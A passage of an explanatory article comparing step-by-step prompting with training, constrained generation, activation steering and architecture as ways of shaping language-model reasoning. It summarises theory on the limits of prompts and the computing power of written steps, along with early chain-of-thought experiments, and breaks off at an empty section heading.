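# Can a prompt control how a language model reasons? Step-by-step instructions compared with training and architecture

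## What a prompt, training and architecture each change in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are large language models with extra training in answering questions. People control them mostly through the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. One of the best-known prompts, "Let's think step by step," asks the model to reason in writing. In 2022 researchers found that this sentence made the models of the time much more accurate on arithmetic word problems. It changes the model's input but not the network itself. Developers can also change how a model reasons by training it further, restricting what it may write, altering its internal state while it runs, or building it differently. How far a prompt can replace these methods, and for how long, depends on what each method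 changes.

### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. The model's neural network takes a sequence of tokens and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the book's example, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. A program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the response.

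The network turns an input into these probabilities using numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The next token therefore depends only on the weights, the text so far and random sampling. A prompt changes the text but not the weights. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this also changes the activations, which are the internal values the network computes from the text.

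Each token the model writes is added to its input, so a sentence the model wrote affects the next token in the same way as a sentence the user typed. This is how written steps can influence an answer.

### One word problem, three replies

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives a short arithmetic problem. Five apples cost 15 dollars. Someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays 50 dollars and gets 20 back. How much does one orange cost? An apple costs 3 dollars, so six cost 18. The buyer spent 30 dollars in all, which leaves 12 for the two oranges, or 6 dollars each.

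In February 2025, Hanada gave ChatGPT the problem and asked for the answer without the reasoning. ChatGPT answered 5 dollars. When Hanada instead asked it to explain its reasoning, it wrote out the price of an apple, the cost of six, the amount spent and the remainder, and answered 6.

In the short reply, the network had to produce the right digit from the problem alone. In the long reply, it first wrote that each apple cost 3 dollars, so the 3 was already in the input when it worked out the cost of six. The 18 and the 30 were likewise in the input when it did the subtraction. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) makes the general point that intermediate text is useful when predicting the answer directly from the question is harder than either predicting the steps from the question or predicting the answer from the steps.

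Two replies illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it. Chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so another run might have answered 6 immediately. Hanada had also told the model to leave out its reasoning in the short reply, so that reply does not show what the model does without instructions. A model given only the question may well write out steps anyway.

Hanada also gave the question to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without any instruction about reasoning. The model wrote several paragraphs before answering 6 dollars. It found the price of an apple, the total spent and the price of an orange, repeated the calculation as a check, and then solved the problem again with two equations. Hanada remarks that this may be too much for such a simple problem.

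Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of intermediate steps by default. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it to do this largely by rewarding correct answers. The steps appear between special markers before the answer and are called the reasoning trace. Reasoning models are now standard. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users pay for those tokens but cannot read them, because OpenAI does not release the raw trace. Its GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects any request that sets the amount of reasoning to "none", so users cannot turn reasoning off through that setting.

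### The formula

All three replies fit one formula. Call the question x, the instruction s, the written steps z and the answer y. The probability that the model gives answer y is then

p(y | x, s) = Σ_z p(z | x, s) · p(y | x, s, z)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every text z that the model could write before answering, including no text. Each z contributes the probability that the model writes those steps, multiplied by the probability that it gives answer y after writing them. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sum for reasoning models, with only the question as input. An instruction is more input, so s joins x wherever x appears. The paper also distinguishes this sum from the probability that the model gives the same answer with no thinking. The two probabilities can differ widely, as the answers 5 dollars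 and 6 dollars suggest. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because there are too many possible texts. In a single run, the model writes one z and continues from there.

We call the factor p(z | x, s) the *steps term* and the factor p(y | x, s, z) the *answer term*.

An instruction can raise a model's accuracy by making it write out steps more often. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it writes steps and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Without an instruction, it writes steps on 20% of questions, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. If an instruction makes it write steps on 95% of questions, its accuracy rises to 87%, even though it is no better at using steps. Writing steps more often can't alone raise accuracy above 90%, the level the model would reach if it always wrote them.

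An instruction can also change the answer directly, since s appears in the answer term too. For example, "Round to the nearest ten dollars" would change the final number even if every step stayed the same.

The weights do not appear as a separate symbol, but both terms depend on them, because the weights determine how the instruction affects the steps and how much the answer depends on the steps. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since requests often come in lists. After developers trained models on large collections of instructions paired with responses, the models answered the same kind of request with an explanation. So when a step-by-step instruction works, it works partly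 because earlier training made the model responsive to it.

### Where each means of control acts

| Means of control | What it changes | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | Changes s; the weights stay the same |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The weights | Can change both terms, for every later question |
| Constraints on generation | Which tokens the program may draw | Rules out some steps or answers, or fixes how they begin |
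| Activation steering | The network's internal state during a run | Shifts both terms while it is switched on |
| Architecture | The kind of computation the network performs | Can replace the written steps with something else |

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, and reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring outputs more probable. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives what such training does to the formula when the correct answer y is known:

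∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) · ∇ log p(z | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights. Training takes the steps that could have led to the correct answer, assigns each a share according to how probable it is given that answer, and adjusts the weights so that the model writes such steps more often. This derivation assumes that the answer follows mechanically from the steps, so training affects only the steps term. Zhou and colleagues drop that assumption, and their version has a second part that adjusts the answer term. Training can therefore change what a model writes and how much its answer depends on what it wrote. A prompt affects both only to the extent that the existing weights respond to it.

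Constraints act later than a prompt, when the program picks a token. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts prompts, which shift the probabilities before any token appears and cannot guarantee a hard limit, with constrained generation, which allows only sequences that obey a rule. For example, an instruction to stay under 200 words makes a longer text less likely, while a program that stops the model at word 200 makes it impossible. Prefilling, in which someone writes the first words of the output and the model continues, is also a constraint because it fixes how z or y begins. Hanada describes a research model called s1 whose developers lengthened its reasoning by blocking the marker that ends the trace and adding the word "Wait". The boundary with prompting is not always sharp. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), for instance,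 leaves the prompt unchanged but adjusts how strongly it influences the choice of each token.

Activation steering adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the network's internal state while it runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a vector of a given size as shifting the log-odds of a concept, such as a persona, by the same amount whatever the input. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated the effect of a prompt as a form of steering and found it less even, with strong interventions on some tokens and almost none on others. Common steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. When they trained a steering method to imitate it, the method outperformed existing ones and compared favourably with prompting on two of their three benchmarks.

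A method is not weak just because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the evidence does not support ranking prompts below methods that reach deeper into the network. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompts with activation steering on personality, sentiment and features of language, and prompts did better overall. Steering matched or beat prompts only for the broadest targets and fell further behind as the targets became more specific. None of these tasks concerned reasoning, so the ranking may not carry over.

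Architecture can change what z is. In latent reasoning models, the intermediate work takes place in internal vectors instead of readable text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how one family of these models works. The model processes the question and produces a vector, then takes that vector, sometimes after a learned transformation, as its next input in place of a token. It repeats this a fixed number of times before it starts to write the answer. Since the question determines the vectors, there is no longer a sum over possible texts. Two such designs, COCONUT and CODI, start from written chains of thought. COCONUT replaces stretches of text with vectors in stages, and CODI trains a model to compress the text into vectors. A prompt can still affect this computation as input, but the intermediate work has no written steps that a prompt could specify or a reader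 could inspect.

### Three things that "shaping reasoning" can mean

A claim that a prompt shapes reasoning might mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **Whether the model writes steps.** In the formula this is the division of probability between an empty z and all the others. The two instructions that Hanada gave ChatGPT differed in exactly this respect.
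- **What form and length the steps take.** An instruction to solve the fruit problem by algebra, or in under fifty words, favours some texts z over others. Anyone can check the result by reading it.
- **What computation yields the answer.** This depends on how the answer term varies with z, and on what the network does internally. Reading the steps does not settle it.

In DeepSeek-R1's solution by algebra, the figure of 6 dollars appeared in the text before the equations did. The algebra may have been a real check, so that a different result would have changed the answer. Or the answer may have been already fixed, and the equations would have ended at 6 regardless. The trace would look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore have to intervene to test *faithfulness*, the degree to which written steps reflect what produced the answer. For example, they can change a step and see whether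 the answer changes.

### Reliable and durable

People who call prompts unreliable often don't separate reliability from durability. A prompt is *reliable* if it works across questions, wordings and models, and *durable* if its effect lasts through a conversation or continues when nobody repeats the instruction.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a strict measure of one part of reliability, reliable@k, which counts a success only when the model handles all k closely related versions of a prompt. When k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% by that measure on IFEval, a test of simple format rules such as a maximum number of words. If each of ten versions had that chance of success and the failures were independent, the model would get all ten right only about 66% of the time. Real versions of one request are not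 independent, and some are harder than the original, so the true figure needs to be measured. But a model can have high average accuracy and still fail often when the wording changes.

How long a prompt's effect lasts depends on how chat software works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function without memory, which takes in a prompt and produces an answer without changing its weights. A chatbot seems to remember because the software sends the earlier conversation with each new message. An instruction from the first message is therefore usually still in the input twenty messages later, but among much more text, some of which may conflict with it. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B broke its word limit in the second and third turns as conflicting requests about style accumulated, and returned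 to it after a reminder restated the rules. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout. An instruction doesn't carry over to a separate conversation unless a person or software supplies it again.

Training changes the model's weights, which the model uses on every call, so the effect lasts across conversations without repeated instructions in the prompt. However, a fine-tuned model can still fail on questions unlike those in its training.

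A model's reasoning steps may not carry over from one turn to the next. According to OpenAI, its models before GPT-5.6 left reasoning from earlier turns out of the next turn's input by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it when available. Under the older default, a model in its second turn could use its earlier answer but not the reasoning trace that came before it.

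## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

In the formula, a prompt changes s and leaves the weights alone. Whether a suitable s exists for a given task, and whether anyone could find it, are partly mathematical questions. Two published results reach different conclusions, both correct, because they concern different networks. One is a proof that a prompt can make a network compute anything computable. The other is a finding that no prompt can make a network sort numbers in the opposite order.

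### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simplified picture of training. A program repeatedly picks a task at random, generates a sequence of tokens from it, and adjusts the network's weights to better predict each next token. A task here is any source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular chance of heads. The network isn't told which task was picked, so its predictions can depend only on the tokens so far.

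The best possible predictor under these conditions is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each task, updates those probabilities as tokens arrive, and averages the tasks' predictions:

p(next token | text) = Σ_τ p(τ | text) · p(next token | text, τ)

Here τ stands for a task. Training fixes each task's starting probability and how the probabilities change. A prompt is the first part of the text, so it can only shift probability from some tasks to others.

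On this account, "Let's think step by step" is evidence that a worked solution comes next rather than a bare answer. The instruction can work without teaching the model anything, if the training data contained worked solutions. Genewein and colleagues worked with coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly, and did not test this instruction.

In theory, a prompt can make a Bayesian predictor optimal if the target is a single task that had a probability above zero in training. Some sequence of tokens will then push the probability of that task close to 1, though it may have to be long.

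Suppose training covered coins of every bias (chance of heads), all equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the target is a coin with a bias of 0.2, a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads gives 21/102, or 0.206. A prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads gives 0.2006. Short prompts are less accurate. Six flips with one head give 0.25, and six with none give 0.125.

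### Where no prompt is good enough

Prompting can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose someone chooses between two coins with equal probability, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and flips the chosen coin repeatedly. Before the first flip, the right prediction for heads is 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the probability that this is the 80% coin rises to 0.8, so the right prediction for heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

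A prompt of 20 flips with 10 heads also gives the right prediction of 0.5 at the start. But after one more head, the predictor has 11 heads in 21 flips and gives 12/23, or 0.52. The balanced prompt was strong evidence for a fair coin, but the mixture contains no fair coin. Leaving out the prompt works better at first, since one head in one flip gives 2/3. But after ten heads in a row, the predictor gives 11/12, or 0.92, which is too high because neither coin has a bias above 0.8.

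The predictor's probability distribution over the coin's possible biases has a single peak, which narrows as flips accumulate. The target distribution has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and no sequence of flips can give the predictor's distribution a second peak.

Genewein and colleagues checked this on two small networks, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and an older type called an LSTM. They trained both on coins of every bias and then tried to adapt them to each target. For the single coin, they tried every possible prompt of six flips and found none that was optimal. They did find an optimal *soft prompt*, a sequence of vectors that an algorithm adjusts freely, so it need not correspond to any tokens. For the two-coin mixture, none of the soft prompts they tried was optimal, even a longer one of 25 vectors.

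Retraining all the weights solved the mixture. On the transformer, so did LoRA, which takes less compute and learns a small correction to the existing weights. On the LSTM, retraining only the layers where tokens enter or leave the network was enough in two cases. The adapted networks stayed accurate over 200 flips, although the researchers had tuned them on sequences of 50. Retraining makes a network worse at its original task, but keeping a copy of the old weights preserves the original network. Genewein and colleagues also point to experiments on large models in which knowledge from training examples generalised worse than the same information in the prompt, so changing the weights is not always the better choice.

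Their other negative case is a task that had zero probability in training and requires behaviour unlike that of any training task. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2137 would not count, even if no training coin had that bias, because training coins with similar biases behave almost identically. It is much harder to say what counts as new for a large language model, since nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data.

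The limit on mixtures may be weaker for language models, because they have learned from text that is far more varied than coin flips. The argument for that limit depends on the even spread of biases in training. If training had covered only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely, and the predictor would handle that mixture correctly. Genewein and colleagues also show that a predictor covering every computable pattern could approximate any computable target with the right prompt, though the prompt might have to be very long. Language models are also not exact Bayesian predictors, because their data, size and training all fall short of the ideal.

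### What a prefix does to attention

There is also a more mechanical argument for the claim that prompts bring out existing skills but do not create new ones. Transformers combine information from different tokens through *attention*. At each position, the network takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. A transformer repeats this in a stack of layers.

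Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens to this average when someone puts a prefix in front of the text. The prefix takes a share of the attention, which we can call a, and reduces the attention to every other token by the same factor, 1 − a. If a position gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half, the words get 30% and 15%. The first still gets twice as much as the second. With a prefix of one vector, the result is

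new output = (1 − a) · old output + a · v

where v is a vector that depends on the prefix and not on the rest of the text. The text affects only a, the strength of the push. This fits the finding by Heyman and Vandeputte that a prompt acts like steering whose strength varies from token to token.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a one-layer network to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix gave 0%. The original network attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that. After retraining, though, the network could no longer sort in ascending order at all.

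Prefixes worked much better when the network had already learned the skill. Another network learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Without a prefix, it performed each task about a quarter of the time, because it had no indication of which one to do. With a prefix trained for one task, it did that task correctly at least 90% of the time. In a 40-layer network, a prefix could combine two skills, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared, a prefix reached only 1% accuracy, even though two layers are enough to solve that task exactly.

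These prefixes were vectors that an algorithm had adjusted at every layer, which gives more control than any wording. A text prompt at the front of the input therefore cannot do anything these prefixes cannot, but success with a trained prefix does not show that words would achieve the same.

The equation describes a single layer that receives the same input with and without the prefix. In a deep network, the prefix alters the first layer's output, which can change the second layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a prefix still allows a narrower range of changes than retraining.

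Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured the effect in language models and found it large. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, a trained prefix changed the attention pattern considerably, even after they excluded attention to the prefix itself. They also compared the internal states of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after adaptation, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The score was 0.998 with LoRA, and 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796 with prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors. LoRA nevertheless performed better than the prefix on their benchmarks.

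The attention plots cover only a couple of example texts, and the similarity score measures attention only indirectly. Still, together with the concession about deeper layers, they are good reason not to rule out that prompts can change what a language model attends to. The theorem holds for a single layer but does not describe a whole deep network, so the one-layer sorting experiment is weak evidence about what a large model can do with a good prompt.

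Wang and colleagues use the same equation to give a different explanation, a tradeoff between the influence of the prefix and that of the input. As the prefix gets longer relative to the input, a increases and the input loses influence; a longer input has the opposite effect. They expect prefixes to lose more influence as models write longer chains of thought, since a short prefix is then averaged with thousands of tokens of reasoning. When they moved the prefix's contribution outside the attention average, accuracy was on average 29.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary prefixes. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the new design was also more flexible in other ways.

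### How long a text prompt should be

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove results about a similar trade-off for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They define a task as a list of questions, each with one exact answer text, and use the same prompt for every question. The prompt succeeds if the model gives the answers a high enough probability.

Yu and colleagues first prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. For any such formula, they construct a transformer and a single question such that finding a working prompt would solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding the best prompt in every case would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for 3-SAT exists.

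Given this theorem, nobody should expect a general procedure that always finds the best wording. The theorem covers the worst case and the single best prompt, so it does not show that good prompts are hard to find for the models and questions people use. Yu and colleagues say that it does not extend to methods that accept a prompt better than its close variants.

Yu and colleagues then vary the length of the prompt relative to the answer. If the answer grows much faster than the prompt, the prompt's influence on later tokens fades, and the average loss per token barely changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. They conclude that a short prompt will "with high probability" fail on a long task that the model cannot solve without it.

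That phrase applies to tasks as the theorem defines them, which can pair any string of tokens with any other, meaningful or not, provided the answers are long enough for the network in question. One of the supporting proofs is a counting argument. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^30 prompts of ten tokens but 10^300 answers of a hundred tokens, so most answers cannot have a ten-token prompt of their own. But almost all of those answers are gibberish that nobody would ask for. The theorems therefore don't show how often a natural instruction such as "think step by step" fails on natural questions.

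The theorem differs from practice in two further ways. First, a tiny change per token can add up. If a prompt lowers the average loss per token by 0.001 on an answer of 10,000 tokens, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Second, the theorem is about the probability of each token in a fixed answer, given the correct earlier tokens, but a model in use generates those earlier tokens itself. If an instruction makes it start with a plan instead of a guess, every later token depends on different earlier text, even if the instruction has little direct influence by then.

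Prompts that are much longer than the answer have the opposite problem. The question becomes a small part of the input, and the model tends towards the same answer for all questions with the same length and last token. If N such questions have N different answers, the average loss cannot fall much below ln N, the loss from giving each answer a probability of 1/N. As with short prompts, the theorem does not give the length at which this begins for any real model.

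Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length can escape both problems. This result is weaker, since it shows only that such prompts help some transformers on some tasks. Based on this result, Yu and colleagues advise putting key information about the answer into the prompt.

They illustrate this with 90 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model solved in one attempt.

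| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| "Please provide a strict proof step by step" | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| The core idea of that problem's solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The core ideas for all 90 problems at once | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The prompt in the third row contains the main idea of the solution, so that row shows the value of a hint rather than an instruction. In the fourth row, the models sometimes applied an idea from another problem. They still solved more problems than with no prompt, so a prompt of this length did not keep them from attending to the question.

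The step-by-step instruction did not change how many problems any model solved, even with ten attempts per problem, but it tended to move the first mistake later in the answer. The models also wrote out their work without the instruction, which let Yu and colleagues compare where the first mistakes fell but left the instruction little to change. Identical counts in all eight comparisons are surprising if the models sampled their tokens at random, and 90 problems are too few to detect a small effect. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theory but not a strong test of it.

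Someone who tries many prompts on a set of examples and keeps the best one may have found wording that suits only those examples. A last theorem, from Yu and colleagues, shows that performance carries over to new questions if the number of examples is large compared with the length of the prompt, and that in general this condition is also necessary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of up to six tokens, their formula requires about 61,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on new questions is within ten percentage points of accuracy on the examples. This bound is cautious because it covers every possible prompt of up to six tokens, including the one that happens to fit the examples best. For a single prompt chosen before looking at the examples, a standard statistical bound requires fewer than 200.

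### Networks built to follow any prompt

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting can be universal despite these limits. It constructs a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the function's input.

The prompt in this proof is a program for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction tells the machine to move left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain value, or halt. Qiu and colleagues choose the network's weights so that it carries out these instructions one at a time and writes down each step. The network works out the current state of the tapes from what it has already written. A calculation that takes a conventional machine t steps takes this network roughly t ·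 log t written steps.

The result does not contradict the limits above. Qiu and colleagues designed the weights to run programs, while Genewein and Petrov studied what a prompt can do with weights trained on something else. The designed network also does exact arithmetic and gives all its attention to the best match, however long the text becomes. In the networks that Yu and colleagues study, attention spreads over the whole text, so the influence of a fixed prompt shrinks as the text grows. Yu and colleagues say that the two results are compatible because their settings differ.

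*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also covers what prompts can and cannot do. To show a limit, it takes a one-layer transformer with fixed weights and constructs two examples that share a token. The transformer's outputs for that token are too closely linked for any soft prompt to make both correct.

How much a prompt can do depends on what training has built into the weights, so prompts are not inherently weak. Compared with a network that has learned to sort digits, one that has learned to follow detailed procedures will respond to a much wider range of prompts. But the universality proof does not show that any existing model has learned to do this. It also does not show that short instructions work, because its prompts spell out the entire procedure, while "Let's think step by step" specifies no procedure and relies on the model to supply one.

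### Why written steps add computing power

The universal network has to write down its steps. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier work had shown, under certain assumptions, that transformers that don't write down their steps cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process all positions at once, but the layers have to run one after another. A longer input adds parallel work but no more layers. This design therefore suits problems that consist of many small independent parts, but not problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

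Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if most of them are. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, for example with its square. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC0.

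Tracking shuffled objects is an example of a problem that is probably outside it. Five objects start in the order A B C D E. The first shuffle swaps the first two objects, giving B A C D E. The second moves the last object to the front, giving E B A C D. The third reverses the order, giving D C A B E. The problem is to find the order after a thousand such shuffles.

A model that writes down the order after each shuffle can solve this easily, because each new line takes the same small amount of work, applying one shuffle to the previous line. A model that has to answer immediately must combine all thousand shuffles within its fixed number of layers. It could merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs, and finish in about ten rounds. But a million shuffles would take about twenty rounds, and the number of layers does not grow. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the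 class in which depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, then no one-pass method with fixed depth can work for lists of every length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the assumption that TC0 is smaller as a widely believed conjecture. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a similar argument for deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected.

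Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power the steps add depends on the number of steps, for an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass, including the shuffles |
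| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Steps proportional to n are enough to handle the shuffles, and steps proportional to n², around a million for 1,000 tokens, are enough to decide whether two points are connected. But they say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The proofs also assume slightly unusual versions of attention and of how the network rescales its internal values.

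Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real ones do. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on modular addition, which suits parallel computation, and on three tasks that seem to require one step after another, namely shuffles, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. On those three, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while transformers that wrote steps succeeded with a few layers.

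Li and colleagues got this result by training the networks on large amounts of artificial data that included the steps, not by adding an instruction. The theorems are limited in the same way, because they show only that some weights exist with which a transformer can solve the problem if it writes steps. In the formula, those weights must make useful steps z probable and make the answer y depend on them correctly. An instruction can make a model write more, but it does not supply weights that correctly update the order of five objects after a shuffle.

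The theorems also imply that writing steps adds the same computing power whether the model does so because of an instruction, because of reinforcement learning or because a program has blocked the end of the trace. Prompts and training can therefore partly substitute for each other if the model can already use steps. By the same logic, an instruction to answer briefly can reduce the model's computing power.

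These results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not show that a particular short problem requires written steps. ChatGPT wrongly gave 5 dollars as the price of an orange in a problem that took only a few operations, and the theory does not rule out doing those in one pass. The error may have come from what the model had learned rather than from its number of layers.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

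A model can also do more sequential computation without writing more text. A *looped* transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. The output vectors of one round become the input of the next, which makes this a form of latent reasoning.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises proofs that looped transformers can carry out every deterministic computation that written steps allow, in as many rounds as there would be steps. When that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, looped transformers can also carry out some computations that written steps cannot.

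The shuffles suggest that this is because a written step adds one token to the text, while a loop updates the vectors at every position at once. A looped network could therefore repeatedly combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs and finish a list of a thousand in about ten rounds. A model that wrote down each new order would need at least a thousand tokens. The comparison covers only deterministic computation, so it excludes any gain from choosing steps partly at random. As with the other theorems, training may not find the weights that the proofs describe. Only experiments on latent-reasoning models such as COCONUT and CODI can test whether it does.

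A user can prompt a model to write more steps, but usually not to run more loops. Developers set the number of loops when they build or run the network, and a prompt can change it only if they let it depend on the input.

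## Experiments on accuracy with and without the instruction to reason in steps

Written steps can add computing power if a model has suitable weights, but only experiments can show how much they help existing models. Researchers usually ask a model the same questions twice, once with a prompt that asks for steps and once with a prompt that asks for only the answer. The gain is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points. On arithmetic problems in 2022, the gain was often 30 to 60 points. Many later comparisons found a gain of a few points or none, partly because newer models often write out steps even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

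### From eight worked examples to one sentence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used no instruction. They put eight solved problems in front of each question. In one of these, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version of the solution gives only the answer, 11. The other version first works out that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. A large model then tends to answer the real question in the same style. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. (PaLM was Google's model at the time.)

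Wei and colleagues also tested three variants to find out why this helped. Examples that gave only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K. Examples with a row of dots instead of working, which gave the model extra tokens but no content, did about as well as examples with answers alone, and so did examples with the working after the answer. This last result fits the formula, in which the steps come before the answer.

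The gains appeared only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the same sentence for every task, "Let's think step by step". They put it at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue, which is strictly speaking prefilling. When the model had finished its steps, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and the model filled in the number.

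The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. InstructGPT here means text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model.

| Prompt | InstructGPT, MultiArith | InstructGPT, GSM8K | PaLM 540B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and a cue for the answer | 17.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
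| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 | 56.9 |

The single sentence produced most of the improvement that the worked examples did. It also compared well with training. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on math word problems scored 33% on GSM8K, or 55% when a second model checked its solutions. The comparison is rough because the prompted model, InstructGPT, was different from the fine-tuned GPT-3.

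How much the sentence helped also depended on the wording of the direct prompt. Kojima and colleagues tested each dataset with two cues, one adapted to the type of answer and the plain "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, direct accuracy was 12.7% with the adapted cue and 54.3% with the plain one. Adding the sentence brought accuracy to 54.8% with the adapted cue, a gain of 42 points, and 52.3% with the plain one, a loss of 2. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers that the scoring program could not read as yes or no. On another yes-or-no task, tracking whether a coin is still heads up after four people may have flipped it, the gain was 79 points in the main result but 34, less than half as much, with the other cue.

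Rewording the step-by-step instruction seems to matter less, at least in recent models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tried four wordings on 29 models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. When they compared the models in pairs, a new wording changed which model gained more from the instruction in only about 2% of pairs.

### Where steps help and where they hurt

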